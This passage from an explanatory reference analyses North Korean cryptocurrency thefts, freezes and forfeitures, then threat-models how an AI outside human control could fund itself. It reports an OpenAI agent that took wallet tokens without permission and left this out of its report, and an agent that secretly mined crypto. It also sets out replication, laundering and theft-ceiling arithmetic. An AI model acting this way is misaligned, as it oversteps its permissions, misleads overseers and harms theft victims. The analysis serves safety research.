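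The formula leaves out the cost of carrying out the theft. CertiK reports that the people who befriended Drift's staff attended conferences over six months and deposited millions of dollars. Wages are probably small compared with the proceeds. CertiK cites a US Army estimate of about 7,000 people in North Korea's cyber units, many of whom spy instead of stealing. Even if each cost the state $20,000 a year, the total would be $140 million a year.

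### Compared with North Korea's economy

Reuters put the sum stolen from Binance at around a sixth of North Korea's gross domestic product (GDP), which implies a GDP of about $38 billion. Lee (2026), in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*, put the sum at 22% of GDP in 2025, which implies a GDP of about $29 billion. Neither article names the source of its estimate, and the two implied GDP figures differ by about $9 billion, which is more than the sum stolen.

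No single figure for North Korea's GDP is very reliable. The country doesn't publish national accounts, so foreign economists, chiefly at South Korea's central bank, estimate its output from evidence such as satellite images and other countries' customs records. They also have to choose which prices to use to value that output. North Korea's official prices and exchange rate are far from those in its markets, and South Korean prices give a different value again.

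The comparison also uses the gross sum. In the middle case, the net proceeds would be 7% to 10% of GDP, depending on which estimate is right. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because GDP measures what a country produces and doesn't count stolen coins.

Foreign-currency revenue is a better comparison, because the state can pay its soldiers and factory workers in North Korean won but needs dollars or yuan for most imports. According to the monitoring team, cryptocurrency thefts made up about a third of North Korea's foreign-currency revenue in 2024, which implies total revenue of about $3.6 billion. The team valued the coins at the time of the theft. If the hackers lost a fifth of that value in laundering, the share would be just under 30%.

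Thefts made up a smaller share of North Korea's foreign currency income in 2024 than in 2023, even though the hackers stole about 50% more, because income from Russia grew faster. The team thinks that arms sales and thefts together probably brought in more foreign currency in 2024 than the country earned before the UN tightened its sanctions in 2016 and 2017.

Lee reports an estimate that North Korea has earned $22 billion since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine. Spread evenly, that is between $4 billion and $5 billion a year. If most of it came after arms shipments began in autumn 2023, the rate is about $7 billion a year. Both rates are higher than the total foreign-currency income implied by the monitoring team's figures for 2024. Both estimates can be right only if Russia paid much more in 2025 and 2026, or paid partly in fuel, food and technology instead of money.

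If the $22 billion figure is roughly right, the middle estimate for Binance equals about half a year's income from Russia. That estimate is far larger than North Korea's recorded exports, which have been at most a few hundred million dollars a year since the 2017 bans took effect. Customs records miss smuggling and most arms sales, so actual exports are higher. But even the UN's 2016 cap on coal, then a leading export, allowed sales of only about $401 million a year, one-seventh of the Binance estimate.

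### Does cybercrime pay for half of the missiles?

The claim that cybercrime funds half of North Korea's missile programme comes from Anne Neuberger, then the US deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, who made it at a public forum in May 2023. Neuberger's figure the year before was "up to a third". NK News' *Cybercrime funds half of North Korea’s missile program, US official says* notes that Neuberger did not elaborate on the new figure. An expert told NK News that the share might have risen because the missiles were costing more while other sources of money dried up.

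The earlier remark was ambiguous. OODA Loop's *North Korea’s increasing use of crypto heists to fund nukes worries US* quotes it with the words "stolen crypto" inserted, which makes it mean that a third of the stolen money goes to missiles. NK News took it to mean that cybercrime pays a third of the programme's costs. If hackers steal $900 million, the first reading implies that $300 million goes to missiles, whatever the missiles cost. On the second reading, the amount depends on the programme's costs and could be much more or much less.

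A month after Neuberger's second remark, US officials at a security conference in Singapore used the same fraction in a different claim, that cybercrime brought in roughly half of North Korea's foreign-currency revenue, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S. to Crack Down on North Korea’s Escalating Cybertheft*. The UN panel repeated that claim in March 2024, but DW's *How crypto heists help North Korea fund its nuclear program* shows that the panel was citing one unnamed member state. If that state was the United States, the UN report did not independently confirm the claim.

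The claim that cybercrime brings in half of North Korea's foreign income is plausible for 2023. The monitoring team's figures imply that hackers stole about $800 million that year. If that was half, the total was about $1.6 billion, or somewhat more if "cybercrime" includes remote workers' wages. Income would then have more than doubled in 2024, which is possible given the arms sales to Russia.

The claim about missiles is much harder to test. Lyngaas's *Half of North Korean missile program funded by cyberattacks and crypto theft* describes US agencies identifying hackers and tracing coins. That work can help show how much North Korea stole, but not what its missiles cost. Much of the cost is domestic labour and materials, which the state doesn't need foreign currency to buy. Neuberger may have meant half of the programme's imports, which would be much less than half of its total cost.

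TRM Labs' figures from 2023 imply that North Korea stole about $800 million in 2022. If cybercrime brought in nothing else, the claim that it paid for half of the missile programme implies that the programme cost at most about $1.6 billion. The cost would have to be lower if launderers took a share or some of the money went elsewhere. Counting wages from remote work would raise the limit.

Neuberger's estimate is good evidence that US officials considered cybercrime a major source of money for the missile programme in 2023, but it doesn't establish a precise share. It is also out of date, because by October 2026 the hackers had stolen about nine times as much that year as in 2022, and Russia had become a large source of income. If the programme still cost $1.6 billion a year, the middle estimate for Binance would cover it for 21 months. Adam Farrar of Bloomberg Economics told Lee that the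 stolen money, together with closer ties to Moscow and Beijing, gives Kim Jong Un less reason to compromise over nuclear weapons.

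## How much has been frozen, seized and returned

By late November 2026, companies had frozen about $2.85 billion of the $6.34 billion stolen from Binance, or 45%. Two months after the Bybit theft, they had frozen under 4% of what was stolen. The share was higher for Binance mainly because the thieves took far more stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze. The issuers also acted much faster than they often had before.

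Freezing coins only stops the thief from moving them. Seizing them puts them in a government's legal custody, but the victim may still wait years to get them back.

### Who can give the money back

After blocking an address, a stablecoin issuer can sometimes destroy the tokens there and create new ones for the victim, which White counts as a full recovery.

Circle, which issues USDC, says it cannot move tokens out of a blocked address. According to a court filing quoted in NewsBTC's *Binance Hack: US Moves to Recover $1.1 Billion* (2026), Circle has agreed to issue replacements to the US government if a judge orders forfeiture. Circle holds a dollar in reserve for each USDC, so if it replaced 1.1 billion blocked tokens and later unblocked the old ones, 2.2 billion tokens would be backed by only $1.1 billion. It therefore has to make sure nobody can ever redeem the old tokens.

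An exchange can return stolen coins more easily, because it holds customers' deposits in its own wallets. But this works only if the thief deposits the coins there and the exchange recognises them before the thief withdraws them.

Bridges and other blockchain services can pause transfers, and validators can refuse transactions from specific addresses. These measures usually leave the coins in a wallet that only the thief can open, so the victim gets nothing back unless the network changes its rules. White expects some of the Binance money to get stuck this way, which would make Binance's loss larger than North Korea's gain. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, is an exception because its Security Council has emergency powers over the software. After the Binance theft, the council moved stolen assets without the thieves' key, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze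 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026).

A court can decide who owns stolen coins, but to stop a blockchain transfer it has to order a company that is able to do so. US prosecutors usually ask for civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against the property instead of a person. In a 2020 case, the Justice Department's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* named 113 virtual currency accounts as the defendants. Anyone with a claim to the property can come forward, and a judge decides whose claim is legitimate. If the government wins, it owns the coins and can give them to the victim.

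### The record so far

The US has brought several smaller forfeiture cases over North Korean money. OffshoreAlert's *USA v. $1.1M* (2024) and *USA v. 1,694,395.463328 Tether* (2024) list two complaints from June and October 2024. CryptoNewz's *US DOJ Seeks to Seize $15M in USDT* describes a larger action over thefts in 2023. *DOJ Seeks To Seize $7.7 Million In Bitcoin, Ethereum, NFTs* describes a case over the earnings of remote IT workers, some of which were in Binance accounts.

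A dash in the table means that there is no clear public figure. The same coins can appear in more than one column.

| Case | Stolen | Frozen | Seized, or claimed in court | Returned | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | $101 million | $68,000 | $81 million (Dhaka order, not carried out) | $35 million | Days for $20 million; nine months for $15 million |
| Ronin, 2022 | $620 million | About $6 million | About $36 million | — | 1 to 11 months |
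| Bybit, 2025 | $1.5 billion | About $55 million | — | About $43 million | Two days for most of it |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.34 billion | $2.85 billion | Over $1.2 billion | — | About an hour for most of the freeze; two weeks for the court order |
| Two US stablecoin cases, 2024 | — | — | $2.9 million | — | — |
| US case over 2023 thefts | — | — | $15 million | — | About two years |
| US case over IT workers' pay, 2025 | Wages, not theft | $7.7 million | $7.7 million | — | 26 months from freeze to lawsuit |

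Bangladesh Bank has recovered 35% of what the New York Fed paid out, a larger share than is known to have been returned from any of the big cryptocurrency thefts in the table. This was partly luck, because a Sri Lankan bank noticed a misspelled name. But the thieves also had to send the money to identifiable people and companies, one of whom later returned $15 million.

Most of the Ronin recovery came in September 2022, when Chainalysis announced that it had helped US authorities seize over $30 million. It estimated that this was about 10% of what was stolen, after accounting for the sharp fall in cryptocurrency prices since the theft. Norwegian police seized about $6 million more in February 2023, and Binance had earlier frozen a similar amount in customers' accounts.

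The four US actions in the table from before the Binance theft add up to only about $26 million, and three of them concern only stablecoins. The money in the $15 million action may have come from four 2023 thefts listed by CryptoNewz. Those thefts cost their victims about $375 million, so the action would cover just 4% of the losses. Courts have also recovered little of the IT workers' pay. Christina Chapman, who ran the Arizona laptop farm, had to forfeit about $284,000 that was due to the North Koreans, less than 2% of what the scheme earned.

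### The response to the Binance theft

Binance and the US government asked the two largest stablecoin issuers for help while the theft was still going on. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that Tether froze more than $1.5 billion of its token, USDT, in 30 minutes, and Circle froze $1.1 billion of USDC. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs put the amount blocked in roughly the first hour at $2.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026). The two companies account for about 91% of everything frozen.

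On 12 November the Department of Justice announced that it had court authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the stolen coins. AP's *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that this money was already frozen. Binance and Circle agreed to the restraining order. Eleven days later, prosecutors filed a forfeiture complaint for about $1.17 billion in USDC, held at 36 addresses on 18 blockchains.

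These announcements can make the recovery look larger than it is. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) points out that the same coins may be frozen first, then put under a court order and later named in a forfeiture complaint. Adding the three figures would give about $5.2 billion, or 82% of the theft, when the real share was 45%. The Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) gives a single total of over $2.9 billion for "the freezing, seizing, and/or the return" of assets, with no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much Binance has got back.

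White thinks Binance will almost certainly recover the frozen stablecoins. This seems likely, because Binance now bears the loss itself, which gives it a strong claim. It had replaced everything its customers lost by 12 November, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*. But the forfeiture complaint asks the judge to give the USDC to the United States, and a court in Abu Dhabi has issued a separate order. People with unpaid US judgments against North Korea might also try to claim the money, although they would have to explain why stolen coins count as North Korea's property.

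The forfeiture complaint also leaves out the USDT, the largest part of what was frozen. Tether may be able to replace those tokens for Binance without waiting for a forfeiture judgment.

### Bybit's bounty

Soon after the theft, Bybit offered a reward of 10% of any stolen funds that people helped recover, which could have come to about $140 million in total. Each reward was to be split equally between whoever traced the coins and whoever froze them.

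Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said on 21 April 2025 that the company had received 5,443 reports in two months and judged 70 of them valid, or about 1.3%. It had paid out roughly $2.3 million. Most of that went to Mantle, the organisation behind cmETH, one of the staked-ether tokens that the hackers took. Holders of cmETH had to wait several hours to exchange it for ether, which gave Mantle time to block the exchange and recover all 15,000 stolen tokens, worth about $43 million.

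Mantle's share was nearly 80% of everything frozen or recovered by then. Without it, the bounty would have led to the freezing or recovery of about $12 million, less than 1% of the theft. Mantle would surely have acted without a reward, since it had good reason to protect its own token.

The bounty mainly attracted people who could trace the stolen coins, but Bybit already knew where most of the coins were. It needed help from services that could freeze them. A service that turned the hackers away would have earned no bounty, because the coins would have stayed in the hackers' wallets.

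### Why so much more was frozen this time

The share of a theft that companies freeze depends on how much of it is in stablecoins and how well they do with each kind of coin:

Share frozen = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Here *s* is the share of the stolen money in stablecoins, *a* is the fraction of the stablecoins that companies freeze, and *b* is the fraction of everything else. The Binance thieves took at least 1.6 billion USDT and $1.1 billion in USDC, so *s* was about 43%. Tether and Circle froze about $2.6 billion of this, which makes *a* about 96%. Companies and networks froze only about $250 million of the other $3.6 billion, so *b* was about 7%. (The thieves may have taken more USDC and swapped it before the freeze, in which case *a* would be lower.)

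The Bybit thieves took ether and staked-ether tokens but no stablecoins, so the comparable figure is just *b*, about 4%. If the Binance thieves had taken no stablecoins either, companies would probably have frozen about 7% of the money. The kind of coins stolen therefore explains nearly all of the difference between the two thefts.

A fast response helped only where someone could freeze the stolen coins. Elliptic quickly identified the Bybit thieves' first addresses, but nobody could block the ether there. Stablecoin issuers can freeze their coins, but they have to act before the thief swaps them. The size of the Binance theft made swapping harder. Suppose the pools that trade USDT for ether held $500 million of each. Under the constant-product rule that many pools use, someone who sold 1.6 billion USDT at once would get only about $380 million in ether. To get a better price, the thieves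 would have had to sell slowly while other traders refilled the pools, but they had only about half an hour before Tether acted.

Circle also changed its practice in the Binance case. Weeks and Kharif report that until recently the company froze tokens only after receiving a court order. In April the Drift thieves turned their takings into USDC and then into ether, apparently without Circle stopping them. Had Circle waited for the order in the Binance case, which came two weeks after the theft, the thieves could easily have swapped the USDC. Without the $1.1 billion that Circle froze, the frozen share would have been 28% instead of 45%.

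Cooperation between companies is a weaker explanation, because Bybit also had plenty of help. Binance needed help from fewer companies. Tether's and Circle's main tokens make up 86% of stablecoins in circulation, so those two companies could freeze most of what could be frozen.

### Will it work next time?

The 45% figure is of little use for predicting how much would be frozen in a theft of ether or bitcoin. The thieves still had about $3.49 billion that nobody had frozen, more than twice the entire Bybit theft. If they had not stolen the stablecoins, the frozen share would have been much lower, but North Korea would have had just as much money to launder.

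Fast freezing is still valuable if Tether and Circle keep doing it. It would make the stablecoins in an exchange's wallets nearly worthless to a thief, and exchanges have to keep many of them available for withdrawals. It could also hurt North Korea later in the laundering, when its hackers usually turn bitcoin into dollar stablecoins to sell to brokers. Investigators sometimes catch the money in that form, as in the US cases over USDT, but they have to trace it first, and in these cases they caught only small amounts.

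The issuers are less certain to do the same for a smaller victim. The Binance theft was the largest in history, and the US government asked for help within minutes. A company that loses $5 million, the median North Korean theft in 2024, may find it much harder to get an answer in half an hour. The next large theft involving USDC will be a better test of whether Circle has changed its practice.

### Mistakes and abuse

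Tether and Circle can block anyone's tokens, including innocent people's. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, warns that not all of the wallets the companies froze after the theft belonged to the hackers. Anyone can send tokens to an address without the owner's permission, so an innocent person may receive stolen coins and then lose access to their own. A government could also press an issuer to freeze the savings of its political opponents.

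Weeks and Kharif report complaints that Tether has no consistent policy. It has let some suspect tokens go and held others indefinitely, and some customers say it charged them a fee to return their money. Circle's old rule, which required a judge to approve each freeze, protected users better but gave thieves plenty of time to escape.

In the Binance case, Circle froze the tokens immediately and a court reviewed the freeze two weeks later. Issuers could make this a general rule by unblocking an address after a fixed period unless a court extends the freeze. An innocent owner might still lose access to their money for days, but the issuer could no longer keep it frozen for years without a court's approval.

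## What the record implies for an AI raising money outside the law

An AI acting outside human control would need money to pay for computers and for people to help it. The argument that it could raise as much as North Korea has four steps:

1. North Korea has raised billions of dollars while sanctions kept it out of most of the world's banks.
2. It did so mostly through work at computers.
3. An AI could do that work.
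4. An outlaw AI could therefore raise similar sums.

The argument that an outlaw AI could raise millions of dollars is fairly convincing, but it is much less so for billions. AI models are getting better at stealing, but a thief who takes billions of dollars in cryptocurrency also has to keep it safe for months while selling it, which is hard for an AI that runs on other people's computers.

### Proof of possibility or upper limit

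North Korea's record is good evidence that an actor shut out of banking can steal billions of dollars and turn at least part of it into goods, but it doesn't reliably show the most that anyone could take. In January 2025, North Korea's largest theft was the $620 million from Ronin. As an estimate of the limit, that figure would have been too low by a factor of ten before the end of 2026.

The record also doesn't show that every skilled hacker could steal as much as North Korea. Greig reports Chainalysis figures that attribute almost 90% of losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 to North Korea. Many other criminals have computers, programming skills and brokers, but together they took only about a tenth. North Korea seems to have some advantage besides technical skill, perhaps that its hackers can practise for years without fear of arrest. An AI with the same skill might not have that advantage.

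### How much of the work happens at computers

Nearly all of the stealing is done remotely, with exceptions such as the people who befriended Drift's staff at conferences. Much more of the work after a theft happens in person, because brokers need bank accounts and somebody has to receive the goods.

An AI might be able to skip much of this. North Korea wants fuel and weapons parts, whose sellers mostly expect ordinary money. An AI would mainly want computing power, and some companies already accept cryptocurrency for cloud servers and for access to AI models, as Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, point out. They describe an AI that pays its own way, which is possible if

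*E*[*R*] ≥ *C*

where *E*[*R*] is the revenue it can expect over some period and *C* is the cost of running it, including failed attempts.

*C* may be low. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's estimate that its model costs about a dollar an hour to run under certain conditions, or $8,760 a year. The median North Korean theft in 2024, worth $5 million, would pay to run about 570 such agents for a year. An AI could therefore keep itself running on far less than North Korea steals.

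### Tests on smart contracts

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold or move coins, and decentralised exchanges run on them. A flaw in a contract's code can let a stranger take the coins. Researchers can let an AI attack a private copy of the blockchain and measure how much it takes.

In a December 2025 study for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested ten AI models on 405 smart contracts that real thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, a model got the code, some programming tools and an hour to end up with more coins than it started with. Together, the models took $550.1 million in simulated money from 207 of the contracts.

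The models' training data might have included accounts of some of these thefts, so the researchers also looked separately at 34 contracts that were robbed after that data ended. Three models together stole at most $4.6 million from 19 of them, and 92% of the money came from two contracts.

The researchers then tested two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running one of the models, GPT-5, on all the contracts cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218. A thief would need about 4.6 million such runs to make $1 billion. But most of the contracts were small, since the researchers included any token with at least $1,000 available for trading.

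Newer models do much better. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts that had been robbed in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which was not available to the general public, took $35 million in simulated money from the 12 contracts, succeeding against every one. The next best model took about $20 million. Since late 2025, the amount that Anthropic's newest model could take had doubled every 0.7 months. At that rate, it would reach about $13 billion in another six months, but this test can't show whether it would, because the 12 contracts held a limited amount of money.

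OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes another test, built from about 120 flaws that professional auditors had found. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72.2% of them, up from 31.9% for GPT-5, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*. Finding the flaws was harder, with a best score of 45.6%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that at least four of the flaws labelled as severe could not be exploited in practice. Removing four flaws out of 120 would hardly change the scores, but OpenZeppelin also criticised the test's methods.

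All these results come from models that are at least six months old, so current ones can probably take more. The tests are still weak evidence about thefts worth billions. Xiao and colleagues left out thefts that relied on stolen keys or deceiving people, so their results don't cover the methods North Korea used against Ronin, Bybit and Binance. The $35 million in the later test is about half of 1% of the Binance loss. The simulation in the 2025 study also gave each model a million coins to start with, worth billions of dollars when the coin was ether, so a real thief might have to borrow money to carry out some of the same thefts.

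### Tests of obtaining money and computers

The UK government's AI Security Institute built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure whether an AI could obtain money and computing power, copy itself to new machines and keep running there. The tasks include passing a financial company's identity checks and buying time on cloud servers. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves to new machines and stay there. The tasks were simplified, and the institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

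Models have since improved at copying themselves. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to break into a server and set up a working AI model on it. In runs where the agent did not refuse, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) succeeded 81% of the time. In another experiment, a small open model spread from one machine to three others, in different countries, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

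The researchers made this easier than usual. Each server had one simple flaw and no other defences, and the machines already had the expensive chips the model needed. Claude Opus copied a model that anyone can download, rather than itself, because its own weights (the numbers that make up a model) were out of its reach. An AI as capable as Opus would have to steal its own weights before it could spread this way, or leave a weaker model to carry on without it.

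Air and colleagues credit METR, which evaluates AI models, with first describing "rogue replication" as a distinct threat in 2024. METR meant AI agents that obtain resources and evade shutdown. AI companies have since given this ability less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic originally included it in the thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards but removed it in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer affects whether the company can release a model.

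*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models up to mid-2025 and called the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two relevant studies pointed in opposite directions. That label describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean that the danger is unlikely. It also predates the rise from 6% to 81%. But the review found that none of the 19 studies came close enough to real conditions to predict what would happen there, and the same criticism applies to the experiment with deliberately weak servers.

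### Incidents outside the tests

In December 2026 the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous AI agent that was looking for credentials to its cloud account. Related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). A person may well have launched the agent. But North Korea's hackers needed similar access for the Bybit and Binance thefts, so an AI that can steal cloud credentials can carry out an important part of such a theft.

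Banks and payment companies are possible targets too. India's cybersecurity agency warned that AI-assisted attackers had triggered unauthorised payments at financial and technology companies (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). But a thief who robs a bank needs an account to receive the money, as the Bangladesh Bank thieves did.

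North Korea's hackers are also using AI for more of their work. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) describes a group that uses AI to attack cryptocurrency developers on a large scale, and Hutchins is highly confident that the group works for North Korea. If such groups come to rely on AI for most of a theft, the amounts they steal will be more direct evidence of how much an AI could steal alone.

AI models have occasionally tried to get resources without permission. In June 2026 an OpenAI research model had to test a trading app on a practice version of Ethereum but lacked the tokens to pay the fees. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model checked 362 addresses whose recovery phrases were public, found one with enough tokens and spent them. The model considered whether it had permission, decided that the spending was acceptable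 because the tokens had no cash value, and left it out of its final report. OpenAI found out three months later. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an agent tried to mine cryptocurrency while a team affiliated with Alibaba was training it.

The OpenAI model was trying to finish its assigned task, so this is weak evidence that an AI would try to finance an escape. It is better evidence that a company can fail to notice what its own model spends.

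### Wages instead of theft

An AI could also earn money from remote jobs, as North Korea's remote workers do. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects. In 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%. An AI with 10,000 jobs, each paying $5,700 a month, roughly what some North Korean workers earn, would make $684 million a year.

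To get the jobs that North Korea's workers get, an AI would need the same false identities and helpers. The pay would probably fall, because an employer who can buy the same work from a legal AI service for a few dollars has little reason to pay a salary for it. The outlaw AI would therefore have to keep passing as human.

Some AI agents already earn money openly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions projects whose agents earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. The sums seem modest, and many of the claims are inflated. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveyed more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects that advertised AI and found that most of the investment agents did not trade on their own. The agent treasuries it examined had over $30 million in paper gains, while people who bought the related tokens had lost $191.7 million.

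### Where an AI would be better or worse off

The table compares an outlaw AI with North Korea. The effects are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| Difference from North Korea | Effect on the sum | How far accomplices could help |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on computers that others own | Lowers it a lot | Some could host copies; a friendly state could do much more |
| Has no brokers or agents abroad | Lowers it | Mostly, since many brokers work for strangers |
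| Has no tolerant neighbours | Lowers it | Very little, unless a government protected it |
| Can't safely wait for years | Lowers it | They could keep the private keys, if it trusted them |
| Has no hackers to arrest | Little difference | They would add people whom police could arrest |
| Works fast, in many copies | Raises it | Little extra help |
| Has no payroll | Raises it slightly | They would want to be paid |
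| Can buy most of what it needs online | Raises what it can use | They could buy the rest |

North Korea's hackers work where no foreign police force can reach them. When US authorities seized the servers behind FaceStealer, the hackers lost equipment they could replace. An AI runs on its servers, so losing them all would end it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls it a misconception that a cryptocurrency wallet makes an AI autonomous, because whoever runs the servers can still switch them off.

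Making copies reduces this danger. According to Qu and colleagues, a group of copies survives if it adds new ones faster than defenders remove them. Suppose each copy makes another every five days on average, while defenders take four days to find and remove a copy. The number of copies then halves about every two weeks, so ten copies fall to about one after 45 days, roughly the time North Korea usually takes to launder a large theft. If defenders took ten days instead, the number would double every week.

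North Korea can leave its share of the Binance money untouched for years, until investigators lose interest or prices improve. An AI in hiding has more reason to sell quickly and accept a worse price, because if every copy of it were gone, the stolen coins would remain on the blockchain but nobody could spend them without the keys.

Copying is also the best reason to think an AI could steal more than North Korea has. One group, TraderTraitor, took most of the money North Korean hackers stole in 2024, which suggests very skilled people are scarce. An AI as good as that group could run hundreds of copies of itself and attack every large exchange at once. It would not steal hundreds of times as much, because few companies hold billions of dollars, and most would probably suspend withdrawals after the first few thefts.

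An AI's speed would give it only a limited advantage. The Binance hackers spent weeks preparing a theft that took minutes, and an AI would also have to wait for people to answer messages and attend interviews. It couldn't sell a billion dollars of ether any faster than North Korea could without pushing down the price.

Saving on wages would help an AI even less, because North Korea's hackers cost little compared with what they steal, and the AI would have to pay for computing power instead.

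North Korea's hackers can keep trying after many failed attempts because they are safe from arrest. An AI could also keep trying after losing copies of itself, provided that a failed attempt did not lead investigators to the remaining copies.

### What accomplices could do

An AI could probably find someone to receive a laptop or open an account. People already do this for North Korea, often for little money. Christina Chapman charged about 1% of what her laptop farm brought in. Qu and colleagues mention a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks, and those people may not know or care what the tasks are for.

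Trust is a bigger problem when the sums are large. A broker who receives $50 million in coins could keep them, and an AI cannot sue. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents use smart contracts as escrow. The contract holds the payment and releases it once the other side has met the agreed conditions. This works when a program can check the result, such as a finished computation, but a program can't tell whether someone has delivered chips to a warehouse.

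Criminals use a cruder solution, "guarantee" markets like Huione's, and an AI could presumably use one under a false name. It could also pay in instalments, so that a dishonest helper could steal only a little. At $100,000 each, $2.8 billion would take 28,000 payments. Software could manage that many, but the AI would need a lot of helpers, any of whom might talk.

North Korea can keep watch on its own people abroad. An AI would have to rely on money or threats to keep its human helpers loyal, and a government could offer them a larger reward for turning it in.

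A state could solve most of these problems at once by giving the AI guarded computers, brokers and time. The state would then control the AI's machines and electricity, so it could demand most of the money. The AI would be much like North Korea's hackers, who steal billions but do not decide how the money is spent.

### A rough ceiling

The scenarios below are this reference's own arithmetic, not forecasts. They start from two pools of money that total about $271 billion. Binance's customers held about $171 billion there at the time of the theft, and smart contracts hold more than $100 billion, according to OpenAI. The total leaves out every other exchange but may count some coins twice.

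The calculation subtracts frozen funds and the launderers' discount from the value stolen, then adjusts for price changes, as in the earlier estimates for Bybit and Binance.

| | Repeat of Binance | Larger campaign | Extreme campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value stolen | $6.34 billion | $27 billion (10% of both pools) | $81 billion (30% of both pools) |
| Share frozen | 45% | 45% | 60% |
| Launderers' discount | 20% | 30% | 40% |
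| Fall in prices before sale | None | 20% | 50% |
| **Net proceeds** | **$2.8 billion** | **$8.3 billion** | **$9.8 billion** |
| Net proceeds if the AI spent coins directly, with no discount | $3.5 billion | $12 billion | $16 billion |

In the extreme campaign, the thief steals three times as much as in the larger campaign but keeps only about 17% more. Most coins fell by around 5% in the day after the Binance theft, so a theft 13 times as large could easily cause a crash. Launderers would also want a bigger discount for handling so much money. And Ethereum's users might rewrite their ledger, as they did after the theft from The DAO, because losing tens of billions of dollars would give them a much stronger reason than they had then.

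These reactions are guesses. If the freezes, the discount and prices stayed the same as in the first scenario, the extreme campaign would bring in $36 billion. That is a better ceiling for these two pools, though a thief would be very unlikely to reach it. To steal 30% of the money at Binance, a thief would have to get into its cold wallets, which the 2026 hackers did not do.

Even large thefts would pay for only a little of the hardware that the biggest AI companies want. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) mentions firms considering $4 billion clusters of AI computers, and talks between Microsoft and OpenAI about a $100 billion computer. A repeat of the Binance theft would not quite buy one of the $4 billion clusters, and the extreme campaign would buy two. An AI would also have trouble hiding such a purchase, because a cluster needs land and power and takes a long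 time to build.

Renting machines would be more practical for an AI that only wanted to keep running. At a dollar an hour per agent, $2.8 billion would pay for about 320,000 agents for a year, if companies would rent to the AI.

### When defenders use AI too

The owner of a smart contract can use the same models as a thief. In the Anthropic study, checking one contract cost $1.22 on average, but finding each flaw with GPT-5 cost $1,738 because almost all the contracts it checked yielded nothing to steal. Owners have an advantage because they need to check only their own contracts and can do so before anyone deposits money.

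Developers don't always fix flaws in time. Xiao and colleagues could not find a way to contact the developer responsible for one of the two new flaws, and four days later a thief exploited it to take about $1,000. The developers behind the other flaw did not reply, but an anonymous volunteer rescued the money. Repairing flaws may also be harder for AI than exploiting them. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws in OpenAI's test but fixed only 41.5%, according to The Decoder.

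The largest thefts began with deceived employees, so better code would not have stopped them. AI could help prevent such thefts by watching for unusual requests. Simpler measures, such as hourly limits on withdrawals, work equally well whether the thief is a person or an AI.

The richest companies will probably become harder to rob, while small and neglected projects stay easy to rob. An AI might then have to rely on small thefts. By CertiK's count, North Korea stole about $560 million in 2025, excluding the Bybit theft. That is far below the amounts in the scenarios above, but it would still pay for tens of thousands of cheap agents.

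### Would firms refuse an AI's money?

Companies that knew they were dealing with an outlaw AI would probably refuse it more firmly than they refuse North Korea. China and Russia have diplomatic reasons to tolerate North Korean traders, but those reasons would not apply to an AI that no government controls. Almost every government would have reason to see such an AI as a threat.

Most companies would not know they were dealing with an outlaw AI, because it could hide behind front companies as Sim Hyon Sop did. Automatic payments would not reveal it either, because many companies now let legal AI agents buy things for them, and a blockchain processes a payment the same way whoever made it.

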